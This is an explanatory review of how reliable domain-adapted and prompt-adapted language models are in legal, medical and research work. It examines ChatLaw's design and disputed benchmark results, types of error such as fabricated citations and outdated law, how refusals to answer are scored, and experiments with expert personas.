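# Cross-disciplinary prompts and specialised language models in law, medicine and research: how reliable they are

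## How a language model is turned to expert work, and how its errors are counted

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to follow the text it receives. Lawyers, doctors and researchers use these models for professional questions in two main ways. Some add specialist knowledge to the prompt, which is the text they enter, or use it to tell the model to act as a specialist. Others use a system that a company or university has built for one profession, such as the Chinese legal assistant ChatLaw. Both methods can produce fluent answers that are wrong.

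A tenant's question shows why people want one answer that draws on several fields. Suppose a 45-year-old woman in England rents a one-bedroom flat from a private landlord. In January 2026 she signed an assured shorthold tenancy, then the usual type of private tenancy, for a fixed term of twelve months. Her multiple sclerosis has since worsened, and a carer who lives elsewhere now stays with her three nights a week. She receives Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes. In June she asks whether she can leave early to move to a two-bedroom flat, and whether the benefit will cover the higher rent.

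She can leave before January 2027, the end date in her agreement. *The Renters’ Rights Act Information Sheet 2026* (2026), the official summary for tenants, explains that fixed terms became rolling tenancies on 1 May 2026 and that a tenant can leave by giving at least two months' written notice. Help with her rent is a matter of benefits law. *Size-related criteria for universal credit housing costs element*, a guide from the housing charity Shelter, explains that Universal Credit allows an additional bedroom where a disabled claimant reasonably requires a non-resident carer who regularly stays overnight, though not necessarily on most nights. The claimant must also receive a qualifying disability benefit, such as the daily living component of Personal Independence Payment, and a local cap limits what Universal Credit will pay. Whether she "reasonably requires" the care is largely a medical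 question. An adviser who knew only tenancy law would correctly tell her that she can leave, but could miss the risk that if she gives notice before she has the evidence for the extra bedroom, she may give up a flat she can afford for one she can't.

### Four ways of adapting a model

Developers train general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on text about many subjects. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine which words it produces. Surveys differ in how they classify the methods of adapting such a model to expert work. *A Survey of Large Language Models in Discipline-specific Research* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists seven techniques, while *Injecting Domain-Specific Knowledge into Large Language Models* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses four categories. For judging reliability, it is useful to group the methods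 by what they change: the prompt, the documents supplied with it, the weights, or the sequence of steps used to produce an answer.

Changing the prompt is the cheapest way to adapt a language model to expert work. The user adds instructions, worked examples or reference text without changing the model's weights, so the effect lasts only while that text remains in the conversation. For example, a tenant could paste in an information sheet on tenancy law and ask for an answer based on it. Telling the model to think carefully about tenancy law, however, gives it no new information about that law. Xiang and colleagues note that results also depend on the prompt writer's skill and on what the underlying model can already do.

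Retrieval automates the pasting of text into the prompt. In a common design, software converts the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compares this with the numbers stored for each passage in a collection, and adds the closest passages to the prompt before the model answers. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) compares answering with retrieval to an open-book exam and answering without it to a closed-book one. The weights again stay the same, and the owner of the collection can replace an old statute without retraining the model. However, a passage can be worded like the question without being relevant to it. When asked about notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, the legal research product Lexis+ AI returned a real case that another judge had decided. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the case matched because the plaintiff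 was named William Luther.

Further training changes a model's weights, so its effects are present in every conversation, whatever the prompt. In continued pretraining, developers train the model on large amounts of raw text from one field, such as judgments or medical papers. In fine-tuning, they use example questions and answers, or examples of a task. The result is a specialised model, and the model it came from is its base model. The training material only runs up to a certain date, so a model whose training on English housing law ended in 2024 would have learned the old rule on fixed terms but not its abolition. Xiang and colleagues list "catastrophic forgetting", the loss of earlier abilities, among the risks of continued pretraining, and weaker general capabilities among those of fine-tuning. The proper comparison for a specialised model is its own base model, because a comparison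 with a weaker model would credit the training with abilities that the base already had.

A workflow breaks the job into several model calls. For the tenant, one call might list the legal, medical and benefits issues, three more might research one issue each, and a last call might combine the results and check for conflicts. A single model with unchanged weights can make all of these calls, but the procedure changes, and often so do the available tools, such as a search engine or a calculator. A workflow costs more and takes longer than a single call, and a mistake in one call can affect later ones. If the first call leaves out the need for a qualifying disability benefit, the later calls may never cover it.

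Companies combine these methods freely. A specialist product, meaning a tool offered to one profession, may combine a general-purpose model with a legal database and a long set of hidden instructions, without using a specialised model. A test of such a product measures the combined performance of its parts, so it cannot show which part is responsible for the result.

### Three meanings of cross-disciplinary prompting

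People use "cross-disciplinary prompting" to mean practices that have little in common, and evidence about one does not apply to the others.

A cross-disciplinary prompt sometimes adds text from another field. A tenant's solicitor, for example, might paste a clinical description of multiple sclerosis above a question about housing. Liang's *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs in Mimicking Human Learning Behaviors* similarly studies whether exposure to one subject, such as economics, affects a model's performance in another, such as computer science. The added text gives the model information the prompt would otherwise lack, which may help or distract it.

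Some prompts assign the model an expert persona by instructing it to answer as a given kind of expert. Others assign a panel, such as a housing solicitor, a neurologist and a benefits adviser who confer and then agree on advice. The instruction adds no facts, but it could change the answer by shifting the vocabulary, the level of detail or the issues raised. A panel inside a single prompt differs from a workflow in which each "expert" is a separate call to the model, because separate calls can use different documents and need not include one another's drafts.

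The phrase can also describe a question that draws on several fields. The tenant's question needs three, even if she types it in plain words with no added text or roles. *XDomainBench* (2026), a set of interdisciplinary science questions, tests whether models can combine knowledge from different domains. A model might do well on each field alone but fail to connect them. For example, it might give the notice period and the bedroom rule correctly without warning her about the order in which to act.

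### Kinds of error

People usually call a model's false output "hallucination", but they mean different things by it. Magesh and colleagues found that one company executive apparently used the word only for invented cases and statutes, while another at the same company used it for any plausible falsehood. Counting five kinds of failure separately is safer.

A wrong answer contains a false statement about the case, for instance that the tenant cannot leave before January 2027. Counting wrong answers still requires a marking rule. Magesh and colleagues mark a response incorrect if any part of it is false, and correct if it is true and relevant, even if it leaves part of the question unanswered, so the adviser who knew only tenancy law would pass.

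A fabricated citation refers to a case, statute or paper that does not exist. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) give the example of "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which appeared in a filing in a Nevada federal court and matches no case. They put hybrids, which combine the name of one real case with the reference number of another, in a separate category. *GhostCite* (2026) points out that academic references follow such rigid templates that a model can easily produce one for a paper that does not exist, whereas the older human errors in names, years and page numbers came mostly from carelessness. A search of the right database will usually expose a fabrication.

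An unsupported citation is harder to catch, because the source is real and someone has to read it to notice that it does not support the claim. Magesh and colleagues give the example of an answer that correctly states that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) describes a subtler form, in which the case and the page both exist and the passage shares the claim's legal vocabulary but does not support it. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, but Magesh and colleagues object that if this means only that the links lead to real documents, a tool that linked every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education* would meet that promise.

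A model can apply a real legal rule to facts from the wrong period. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) distinguishes two forms of this mistake. In "post-cutoff staleness", the model applies a rule that the legislature has since replaced. The paper's example is a German tenant who, in February 2025, objects by email to a termination. The objection is valid, but before 1 January 2025 it would have needed a signed letter. In "recency bias", the model applies the new rule to old facts. For example, in March 2017 German police could not order a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver while a judge was available to decide, but an amendment that August let them do so. Both mistakes are now possible in English tenancy law, since the old rules may still govern a tenancy whose landlord served notice before 1 May 2026. Retrieval helps only if the collection is current,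 because an outdated document can make the model change a correct answer to a wrong one, a danger that *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes.

A reply makes a harmful omission when it leaves out something the person needs. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026), a set of clinical scenarios, scores omissions from 0 to 4 and harmful statements separately from 0 to 3. In one scenario, a patient has taken a high dose of alprazolam, a sedative, for three years. The patient has ten days of pills left, the next psychiatrist's appointment is six weeks away, and the family doctor will not prescribe. A reply could warn against stopping suddenly, list the danger signs and recommend seeing a doctor, all without a false sentence, and still give the patient no plan for reducing the dose. That omission matters because withdrawal can cause seizures.

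*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) connects this to two standard measures. Precision is the share of recommended actions that are appropriate, and recall is the share of appropriate actions that are recommended. If a case calls for five actions and the answer gives three of them and nothing else, precision is 100% and recall is 60%. To measure recall, experts must first list what a complete answer contains, so the reliability of an omission score depends on the quality of that list.

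### Abstention, and the step from item to document

A model can also abstain, or decline to answer when it does not know. An accuracy figure that ignores abstention can mislead. Suppose two models are asked the same 100 questions. Model A answers 70 correctly and replies "I don't know" to the other 30. Model B gives the same 70 correct answers and guesses the rest, getting 6 right and 24 wrong. B scores higher on correct answers, 76 to 70, even though it gave 24 wrong answers and A gave none. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use a similar pair to argue that ordinary right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing.

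Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question, award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability *p* of being right then scores *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) on average, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. When *t* is 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point, so Model B's score drops to 52 while Model A's stays at 70. When *t* is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and Model B's score drops to −140.

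An error count alone can also mislead, since a tool that refuses every question makes no false statements. Reports should therefore give both the share of questions answered and the share of those answers that are wrong. Model A answered 70% of questions and got none of those answers wrong, while Model B answered every question and got 24% wrong. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) reports both figures and does not treat a lower answer rate as a failure without giving the error rate. Which model is preferable depends on the use, because a refusal can itself cause harm, as it does for the patient with ten days of pills.

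Error rates also depend on the unit counted. Studies often report errors per question or per citation, while a lawyer files a whole brief. If each citation has a probability *r* of being bad, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one bad citation among *n* is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. At an error rate of 1%, a brief with 30 citations has a 26% chance (1 − 0.99^30) of containing at least one bad citation.

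| Error rate per citation | 10 citations | 30 citations | 100 citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% |

Errors may well cluster, for example in briefs on obscure subjects, so treating them as independent is a simplification. With an average error rate of 1% per citation, the chance that a 30-citation brief contains at least one error could be as low as 1%, if every citation in an affected brief were wrong, or as high as 30%, if no brief had more than one error. If errors were independent, keeping that chance to 1% would require an error rate of about one citation in 3,000. At the 1% error rate, a reviewer who caught nine in ten of the bad citations would reduce the chance from 26% to about 3%.

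### What each kind of study can show

A benchmark, a fixed set of questions with agreed answers, compares models under equal conditions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) scores multiple-choice questions separately from written answers, because picking the right option out of four is easier than producing the rule unaided. Developers' own tests are usually benchmarks too, with the added problem that the seller chose the questions and the rivals. A controlled experiment changes one thing, such as the persona in the prompt, so researchers can attribute a difference in the results to that change. In a blind comparison of products, the graders do not know which tool wrote which answer. This shows how the tools performed as sold at that date, but not why. Many of these studies use a model judge, a language model that marks other models' answers,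 and its marks need checking against those of human experts.

Only a trial with users shows whether people decide better with the tool than without it, because they may ask poor questions, ignore good advice, or accept a wrong output because a machine produced it (automation bias). Records of errors in court filings, clinics and journals show that failures occur in practice and what form they take. These records rarely give an error rate, because nobody knows how many documents people wrote with the same tools or how many errors went unnoticed.

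## ChatLaw: how it was built and what its developers' tests show

ChatLaw is a Chinese legal assistant that researchers at Peking University released in June 2023 and rebuilt in 2024. It combines further training on legal text with retrieval, and the 2024 version adds a workflow of several model calls. Its developers report that each version beat GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, on questions from China's legal examinations. ChatLaw scored much lower in other researchers' tests, though none of those tests clearly covers the 2024 version.

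### The 2023 version

*ChatLaw* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a specialised model with search tools attached. The team built a version with 13 billion weights from Ziya-LLaMA-13B, a general-purpose model adapted to Chinese, and one with 33 billion weights from Anima-33B. The training text included legal news, forum discussions, statutes, judicial interpretations, real consultations copied from the web, and multiple-choice questions like those in the bar examination. The team also used ChatGPT to generate examples.

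People rarely describe their problems in the words of a statute, and the team found that an ordinary search by meaning often gave poor results when the question was vague. They therefore trained a second model to pick out keywords. The software turns each keyword into a list of numbers, *k*ᵢ, and the whole question into another list, *s*. It then combines the two:

*v*ᵢ = *k*ᵢ/‖*k*ᵢ‖ + α · *s*/‖*s*‖

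Dividing each list by its length, ‖*k*ᵢ‖ or ‖*s*‖, puts the keyword and the question on the same scale, and α sets how much the whole question counts. The software compares each *v*ᵢ with the numbers stored for every law in the database, adds up each law's similarity scores across the keywords, and returns the laws with the highest totals. A law that resembles several keywords can therefore rank above one that closely matches only one.

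The paper's examples show the weakness of matching by resemblance. One user asks what to do about a company that suddenly wants to dismiss them for no reason. The keyword model extracts "company", "labour dispute", "contract", "dismissal" and "compensation", and the search returns two articles of the Labour Contract Law. Article 41 covers large-scale redundancies, and Article 37 lets an employee resign with 30 days' notice. Neither covers dismissing one worker without a reason. Another user complains that someone has used their photograph to spread illegal statements online. The search returns a relevant article of the Civil Code, but also one from the 2009 Tort Liability Law, which the Civil Code replaced in January 2021.

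Because retrieved passages can be wrong, Cui and colleagues added a "self-suggestion" step meant to help the model overcome these errors before it replies. They report no test of how often this works.

The developers tested the models on multiple-choice questions. They collected 2,000 questions from ten years of national judicial examinations and found that every model's accuracy was "generally quite low". They ranked the models by Elo rating, a system from chess that scores players by whom they beat, rather than by accuracy. ChatLaw ranked above GPT-4, but a model that wins more often may still get most of the questions wrong. The developers attributed ChatLaw's result to training it on a large number of multiple-choice questions.

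### An outside test of the 2023 models

Three months later, Fei, Shen and colleagues (2023) published LawBench, a benchmark of 20 tasks in Chinese law. The tasks include reciting an article of a statute, identifying what two parties dispute, predicting a charge or a prison term, and answering a question from a member of the public. The team tested 51 models, nine of them specialised in law. GPT-4 averaged 52.35 out of 100, ChatGPT 42.15 and ChatLaw-13B 32.76. Qwen-7B-Chat, a general-purpose Chinese model with about half as many weights as ChatLaw-13B, scored 37.00. But ChatLaw-13B came second among the nine legal models, just behind Fuzi-Mingcha. The larger ChatLaw-33B scored 26.14.

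Two of the tasks use four-option questions from legal examinations, the kind of question on which the developers had ranked ChatLaw above GPT-4. ChatLaw-13B got 28.4% right on one and 28.8% on the other, against 55.2% and 48.6% for GPT-4. Guessing would give about 25%. The marking program counted a response as wrong if it found more than one option in it, which may have lowered ChatLaw's scores, but the same rule applied to GPT-4. The two teams may also have tested different models, which could explain the conflicting results. Cui and colleagues say they trained separate models for separate jobs, including multiple-choice questions, so the 13B model they released may not be the one that topped their ranking.

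ChatLaw-13B scored far above its base model, Ziya-LLaMA-13B, which averaged 17.99. But half of that gain comes from the two tasks on prison terms, where Ziya scored below 1 and ChatLaw-13B above 73. Several general-purpose models with no legal training also scored above 70 on these tasks, so Ziya probably gave answers that the marking program could not read. On the tasks that test memory of the law, ChatLaw-13B scored slightly below Ziya (21.63 against 22.52). Much of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to answer in the expected format.

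### The 2024 redesign

For the 2024 version, the team changed the base model, the training data and the structure of the system. They started from InternLM2, a newer general-purpose Chinese model, and trained it on about 4 million samples. They turned statutes and judgments into completion exercises, in which the model had to supply the full text of a provision or fill in a judgment from its basic details. They converted consultations into questions and answers, and attached reference passages to only some of them so that the model could answer with or without them.

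The new model uses a design called mixture of experts. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which draws in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which then processes each token separately. The team made four copies of InternLM2's feed-forward parts, called experts, and added a small router that picks two of the four for each token. This adds weights to the model but takes less computation than running all four experts.

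The router's choice is simple arithmetic. Let *x* be the list of numbers that represents a token when it reaches the layer. The router multiplies *x* by a table of trained weights, which gives one score for each expert, *s*₁ to *s*₄. It then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

*G*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / [exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + exp(*s*₃) + exp(*s*₄)]

It keeps the two largest shares. If these belong to experts 1 and 2, the layer's output is

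*G*₁ · *E*₁(*x*) + *G*₂ · *E*₂(*x*)

where *E*₁(*x*) is what expert 1 computes from *x*. With scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, for example, the shares are 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%, so the layer adds 0.64 times the first expert's output to 0.24 times the second's.

Nothing in ChatLaw's mechanism guarantees that its four experts specialise in different fields of law, although Cui and colleagues write that different experts address different legal issues. The router chooses afresh for every token in every layer, so one sentence about child custody may pass through all four experts. The experts begin as identical copies, and the published training formula rewards only correct prediction of the next token, so they could come to specialise by grammar or punctuation as easily as by field of law. The team could have checked by counting how often each expert handles tokens from criminal, family and contract questions,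 or by switching one expert off to see which field's answers got worse, but the paper reports neither test.

### A divorce consultation, step by step

Separately, the redesign has "agents", which are roles that the model plays in a workflow. Each agent's output becomes part of the next agent's input. The team modelled the sequence on the way a law firm works and illustrated it with a divorce consultation.

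A legal assistant first interviews the client. It uses a knowledge graph, a map of linked legal facts and concepts, to ask for whatever the client has left out. In a divorce, the relevant facts usually include whether both spouses agree, what they own and whether they have children.

A legal researcher then searches the internet for current provisions and relevant cases, and corrects wrong or outdated law. This step could help with family law, for example. In January 2021 the Civil Code replaced China's Marriage Law and introduced a 30-day waiting period for couples who divorce by agreement, so a model trained mostly on older text might omit the waiting period.

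The next agent gives advice, using the client's facts and the law that the researcher found. The last one drafts the written document.

If an agent's output doesn't fit a set template, the system generates it again. This checks only the output's form, so an invented article number in the right place would pass. The check would also miss a gap in the interview, such as not asking about a flat that one spouse bought before the marriage.

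In an online trial, some users did not want the service to store sensitive details, while others wanted it to keep their conversations so they would not have to explain their case again.

### The developers' tests of the redesign

On LawBench, Cui and colleagues report an average score of 60.08 for the new ChatLaw and 52.35 for GPT-4. The averages combine several kinds of score, so 60.08 does not mean that 60% of the answers were right. The consultation task is closest to ChatLaw's purpose, but LawBench scores it only by how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer. Fei and colleagues concede that this cannot fully reflect how a person would judge the answer.

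GPT-4's scores in the ChatLaw paper are identical to those Fei and colleagues published in September 2023. Fei's team ran GPT-4 on a setting that adds random variation, so a new run would almost certainly have produced slightly different scores. The ChatLaw team evidently reused the old results, so they compared their 2024 model with GPT-4 as it was in 2023.

The other main test used the objective questions from five years of the national examination for legal professionals.

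| Examination year | ChatLaw (2024 version) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 113 | 102 |
| 2019 | 124 | 108 |
| 2020 | 143 | 82 |
| 2021 | 115 | 82 |
| 2022 | 78 | 118 |
| Average | 114.6 | 98.4 |

Cui and colleagues describe ChatLaw as consistently better than GPT-4, but it scored 40 points lower in 2022. They give GPT-4's average as 104, although the yearly scores in their paper average 98.4. This error understates ChatLaw's average lead, which is 16.2 points when calculated from the yearly scores. The paper gives neither the maximum mark nor the pass mark, so readers cannot tell from it whether either model would have passed.

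The 2022 result is important because that examination was the most recent. Old examination questions circulate widely online, often with answers, and a model trained on them can score well by reproducing memorised answers. ChatLaw's developers had deliberately trained the 2023 version on questions of this type. If the newer training data also contained past papers, we would expect high scores on the older examinations and a drop on the latest, as the table shows. GPT-4 gained 36 points on the 2022 examination, so the questions were not harder for every model. Still, one bad year is weak evidence, and nobody outside the team has shown that the training data and the examinations overlap.

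The same doubt applies to LawBench, whose creators took most of its questions from public sources. In several tasks, the model gets the facts of a published criminal judgment and must predict the charge or the sentence. ChatLaw's training data included published judgments, so it may contain some of the same cases and their outcomes. Fei and colleagues warned about such leaks and suspected one in Fuzi-Mingcha, which scored 97.59 on reading comprehension when every other model scored below 65.

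Clean comparisons are hard to find for later legal models too. In *InternLM-Law*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that their legal model beat all its rivals in an evaluation that included LawBench's 20 tasks. Five of these researchers had also helped to create LawBench. In *Large Language Models Meet Legal Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the field, Hou, Ye and colleagues (2025) list LawBench among the sources of InternLM-Law's training data. If that data included the test questions, or close copies of them, the result is weak evidence of how the model would handle a new case. Hou, Ye and colleagues could find no statement of where ChatLaw's fine-tuning data came from.

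Cui and colleagues also compared ChatLaw with other models on real consultations and report that it did better on several qualities. This test comes nearest to actual use, but they describe the grading only briefly. They write that experts judged the output of a single interaction using a measure called Pass@1. In programming, Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves at the first attempt, and an automatic test decides whether the code works. With legal advice, a person has to decide what counts as a pass, and Cui and colleagues do not define this in their methods section. They also do not state there how many experts took part, whether the experts knew which model had written each answer, or how often they agreed. In the list of contributions, the "manual evaluation" is credited to one co-author, who also helped to revise the paper. A co-author has a stake in the result and may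 still have graded fairly, but blind grading by outsiders would have removed the doubt about bias.

### Whether the workflow reduces hallucination

The team's most important claim for the redesign is that the sequence of agents significantly reduces errors and hallucinations. Testing this would mean asking the same model the same questions with and without the agents, then counting the fabricated citations, unsupported citations and wrong answers in each set. The paper reports no such experiment and no hallucination rate for either version. LawBench and the examinations cannot replace that experiment, because they score answers to fixed questions and do not include a client interview. The only support for the claim is the logic of the design and an illustration in which the researcher agent corrects an error.

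Giving a model the current statute is a sensible way to make it less likely to invent law, but it does not always help. LawBench tests this directly by having models predict a prison term, first with only the number of the relevant article and then with its full text. With the full text, GPT-4's score fell from 82.62 to 81.91, and ChatLaw-13B's from 76.18 to 73.57. These are 2023 models, and newer ones may use such material better.

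Irrelevant legal documents do more damage. In *LegalGraphRAG*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked a model to name the charge in Chinese criminal cases. It was right 42.8% of the time with correct reference material, and 29.8% after they added six plausible but irrelevant documents. An agent that searches the open internet could easily retrieve such documents.

Chen and colleagues also ran a kind of experiment that ChatLaw lacks, removing one part of their system at a time and measuring accuracy again. Their system resembles ChatLaw's workflow. A "Researcher" finds cases and statutes, an "Auditor" checks whether each statute applies, and an "Adjudicator" decides. The full system named the right charge in 40.9% of cases. Accuracy fell to 36.9% without the Researcher, to 37.5% without the Auditor, and to 33.7% without the structured database of law that both use. This is some evidence that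 separate research and checking steps can help, but the gains are modest and concern the choice of a criminal charge. They do not show how often ChatLaw invents law in a consultation, and ChatLaw's published workflow has no separate agent that does the Auditor's job.

### Later tests by other researchers

Most later results for ChatLaw concern the 2023 models. A survey by Hou and colleagues, which lists only the ChatLaw models from June 2023, collected scores on four Chinese legal benchmarks: 32.76 on LawBench (for ChatLaw-13B), 25.77 on LAiW, 17.90 on LexEval and 14.20 on DISC-Law-Eval. Legal models with less than half as many parameters scored higher on both LAiW and LexEval.

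*LexEval* (Li, 2024) is the broadest of the four, with 14,150 questions in 23 tasks that test ethical judgment as well as legal knowledge and reasoning. *PoliLegalLM* (2026), a report on a newer Chinese legal model, still uses it as one of its benchmarks.

The most recent test to include ChatLaw, *Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, January 2026), has twelve tasks in labour law, from reciting statutes to working out which payments a worker could claim. ChatLaw averaged 0.21 out of 1. Two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, averaged 0.57 and 0.61.

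Three features of the test make this wide gap hard to interpret. Lan and colleagues do not make clear which version of ChatLaw they ran. They describe a model built on Ziya-LLaMA-13B, like the 2023 version, but with the mixture of experts and agents of the 2024 version. They also gave no credit for answers in the wrong format, which penalises a model that gets the law right but doesn't follow instructions about brackets and labels. Finally, a model from OpenAI, which also developed GPT-4o, marked five of the twelve tasks. Lan and colleagues' own specialised model came first after training on 51,236 examples in the same format as the test, so that result has the weakness of any developer's test. They had less reason to favour GPT-4o over ChatLaw.

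Other recent benchmarks concentrate on general-purpose models. *CLaw* (2025), which tests how precisely models recall Chinese statutes, covers ten general-purpose models and excludes those with legal fine-tuning. *DLawBench* (2026) is closer to ChatLaw's purpose because the model must question a client over several turns before advising. General-purpose models take the top nine places in its ranking for Chinese law. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 leads with 0.767 out of 1 for drawing out information and 0.612 for resolving the legal problem. Claude Opus 4.7, in seventh place, scores 0.619 and 0.468. ChatLaw's workflow also begins with a client interview, a task on which these much newer models still fall well short of a perfect score. The ChatLaw paper gives no separate score for this step.

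## Prompt experiments: expert roles and material from other fields

Several researchers have tested adding an expert role, such as "You are an experienced housing solicitor", or a chapter from another subject to a prompt, by asking a model the same questions with and without the addition. Expert roles changed the style of the answers more reliably than their accuracy, and textbooks from other subjects did not reliably improve the answers. Prompts that supplied missing facts or showed how to work out an answer did better, although most of that evidence comes from 2023 models.

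### Textbooks from other subjects

The most direct test of mixing fields is Liang's undergraduate thesis, completed at Dartmouth College in June 2025. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered multiple-choice computer science questions from the Advanced Placement exams, which American secondary-school students take for university credit. The model could consult exam-preparation books in one or two of seven subjects: computer science, economics, psychology, Latin, calculus, statistics and literature. The method was retrieval, although Liang calls it "training". OpenAI's software searched the books in a file store, and the model's weights never changed.

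Seven subjects make 42 pairings, because Liang counted psychology followed by economics separately from economics followed by psychology. Liang ran each condition five times, first with direct answers and then with an instruction to reason step by step. The averages below for groups of pairings are calculated from the individual scores in the thesis.

| Books supplied | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning |
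|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 72.5% |
| Computer science only | 67.5% | 73.0% |
| Computer science and one other subject (12 pairings) | 66.7% | 69.6% |
| Two other subjects (30 pairings) | 69.7% | 70.1% |
| All 42 pairings | 68.9% | 69.9% |

With direct answers, the 42 pairings averaged 1.36 points above the computer science book alone and 1.64 points below the model with no books. The whole gain over the computer science book came from the 30 pairings that left it out. In the other 12, adding a second subject lowered the average slightly, and only two pairings scored above the computer science book alone. These results do not support Liang's interpretation of the gain as a sign that material from other fields counters the "rigidity" of studying only one.

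A simpler explanation is that irrelevant passages from the computer science book may have made the answers worse. A search for text resembling a programming question will retrieve many passages from a programming textbook, some of them irrelevant, but few from a Latin textbook. This is a guess, because Liang does not report which passages the search returned. In any case, the apparent advantage of mixing disappeared with step-by-step reasoning. Only one of the 42 pairings, economics followed by calculus, then beat the computer science book alone, by half a point.

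No pairing significantly beat the model with no books. The highest direct score was 72.5%, for psychology followed by economics. The same books in the opposite order scored 67.0%, and Liang suggests that psychology prepares the model for what follows. But the thesis compares each pairing with two baselines, for a total of 84 tests, and also compares 21 pairs of opposite orders. Liang reports 16 significant differences among the 84 tests and three among the 21, without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about four and one would be expected by chance. Some of the 16 may well be real. The evidence for order effects is weaker, because a simple correction for 21 tests requires a *p*-value below 0.0024 and the smallest was 0.025.

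The number of questions is also in doubt. Liang gives it as 60, but every score from a single run is a multiple of 2.5%, and 67.5% of 60 would be 40 and a half questions. The scores fit a test of 40. In that case the three-point gap between no books and the computer science book is little more than one question. Running the same questions five times measures variation between runs, but not how the model would do on different questions. With a new set of 40, a score near 70% would typically change by about seven points. The thesis also gives GPT-4o's score without books as 67.5% in an earlier comparison of models, so two measurements without books differ by as much as the supposed effect of the textbook.

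The experiment gives a reason to doubt that reading about just any second field improves a model's thinking in general. It does not test cases where the second field contains information needed for the answer. GPT-4o could already answer most of these school-level questions from its training, so the books had little to add.

### Expert roles on questions with fixed answers

An expert persona adds no facts, so any benefit must come from drawing out information already in the model. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested expert personas on nine models from 2024, in the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The models ranged from about 2 billion to 72 billion weights. The 27 tasks contained 21,575 questions, including 1,101 on law and 818 on health from MMLU-Pro, a set of professional-level multiple-choice questions.

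Some personas, such as "You are an expert in law", were the same for every question in a subject. For others, a model read each question and wrote three increasingly specific personas. For example, one question asks for the best constitutional argument against a US state law that lets only residents who are American citizens own farmland. Its personas are an expert in law, an expert in constitutional law, and an expert in constitutional challenges to state statutes.

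Depending on the model and the kind of persona, expert roles improved accuracy or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks. Llama-3.1-70B did best. Personas at the middle level of narrowness improved its accuracy on 37% of the tasks and lowered it on none. Gemma-2-27B did worse with the narrowest personas, which lowered its accuracy on 22% of the tasks, twice as many as they improved. Across all nine models, the two narrower kinds of tailored persona brought small but significant gains, while the fixed personas brought no significant gains.

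Surprisingly, it hardly mattered whether the expert came from the right field. Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared personas with expertise in an unrelated field, a related field and the question's own field. Each step closer added 0.2 percentage points on average, so an expert in the right field beat one in an unrelated field by about 0.4 points. If the role worked by giving the model access to specialist knowledge, the difference should be much larger.

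The effects also varied by subject. Expert roles helped or did no harm on history questions in every model, but they harmed or failed to improve answers in physics and engineering. The paper's discussion does not single out law or health, so lawyers and doctors cannot tell from its overall figures how a role will affect answers in their own fields.

Irrelevant details lowered accuracy more than expert roles raised it. The team told the models "Your name is Fatima" or "Your favorite color is green", using twelve names and six colours, and recorded the worst result in each set. The largest drop was almost 30 percentage points. Picking the worst of twelve results exaggerates the problem, since one of them will usually be low by chance. But the average effect, analysed separately, was also a significant drop, and larger models were no more robust than small ones. Adding an instruction to ignore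 irrelevant attributes helped only the models with at least 70 billion weights. Companies often give an assistant a name and a personality in its hidden instructions, so they have reason to test it without those details too.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, report a more consistent loss of accuracy. On MMLU, an older benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a short one-sentence persona and 66.3% with one of about 150 tokens. These figures appear to be for Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 71.7% without a persona in the paper's main results. Those results cover five models, all with 7 or 8 billion weights.

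| Model | MMLU, no persona | MMLU, expert persona |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 46.3% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 50.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 34.4% |

Many of these "expert" personas were not experts in the subject of the question. The team assigned one persona to each of MMLU's four subject groups, using a science and engineering expert for STEM, a humanities scholar for the humanities, and a helpful assistant for both social sciences and "other". MMLU's standard grouping puts law under humanities and medicine under "other", so the models were told to answer legal questions as a humanities scholar and medical questions as a helpful assistant, not as a lawyer or a doctor.

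Hu and colleagues write that the persona lowered accuracy in all four groups, but in the main results Qwen2.5-7B lost accuracy only in the two groups where the persona was a helpful assistant, not in the two where it was an expert. Llama-3.1-8B lost accuracy in every group, and in social sciences it fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Losing some facts would not by itself push accuracy below chance, so the persona probably disrupted how the model chose between answer letters.

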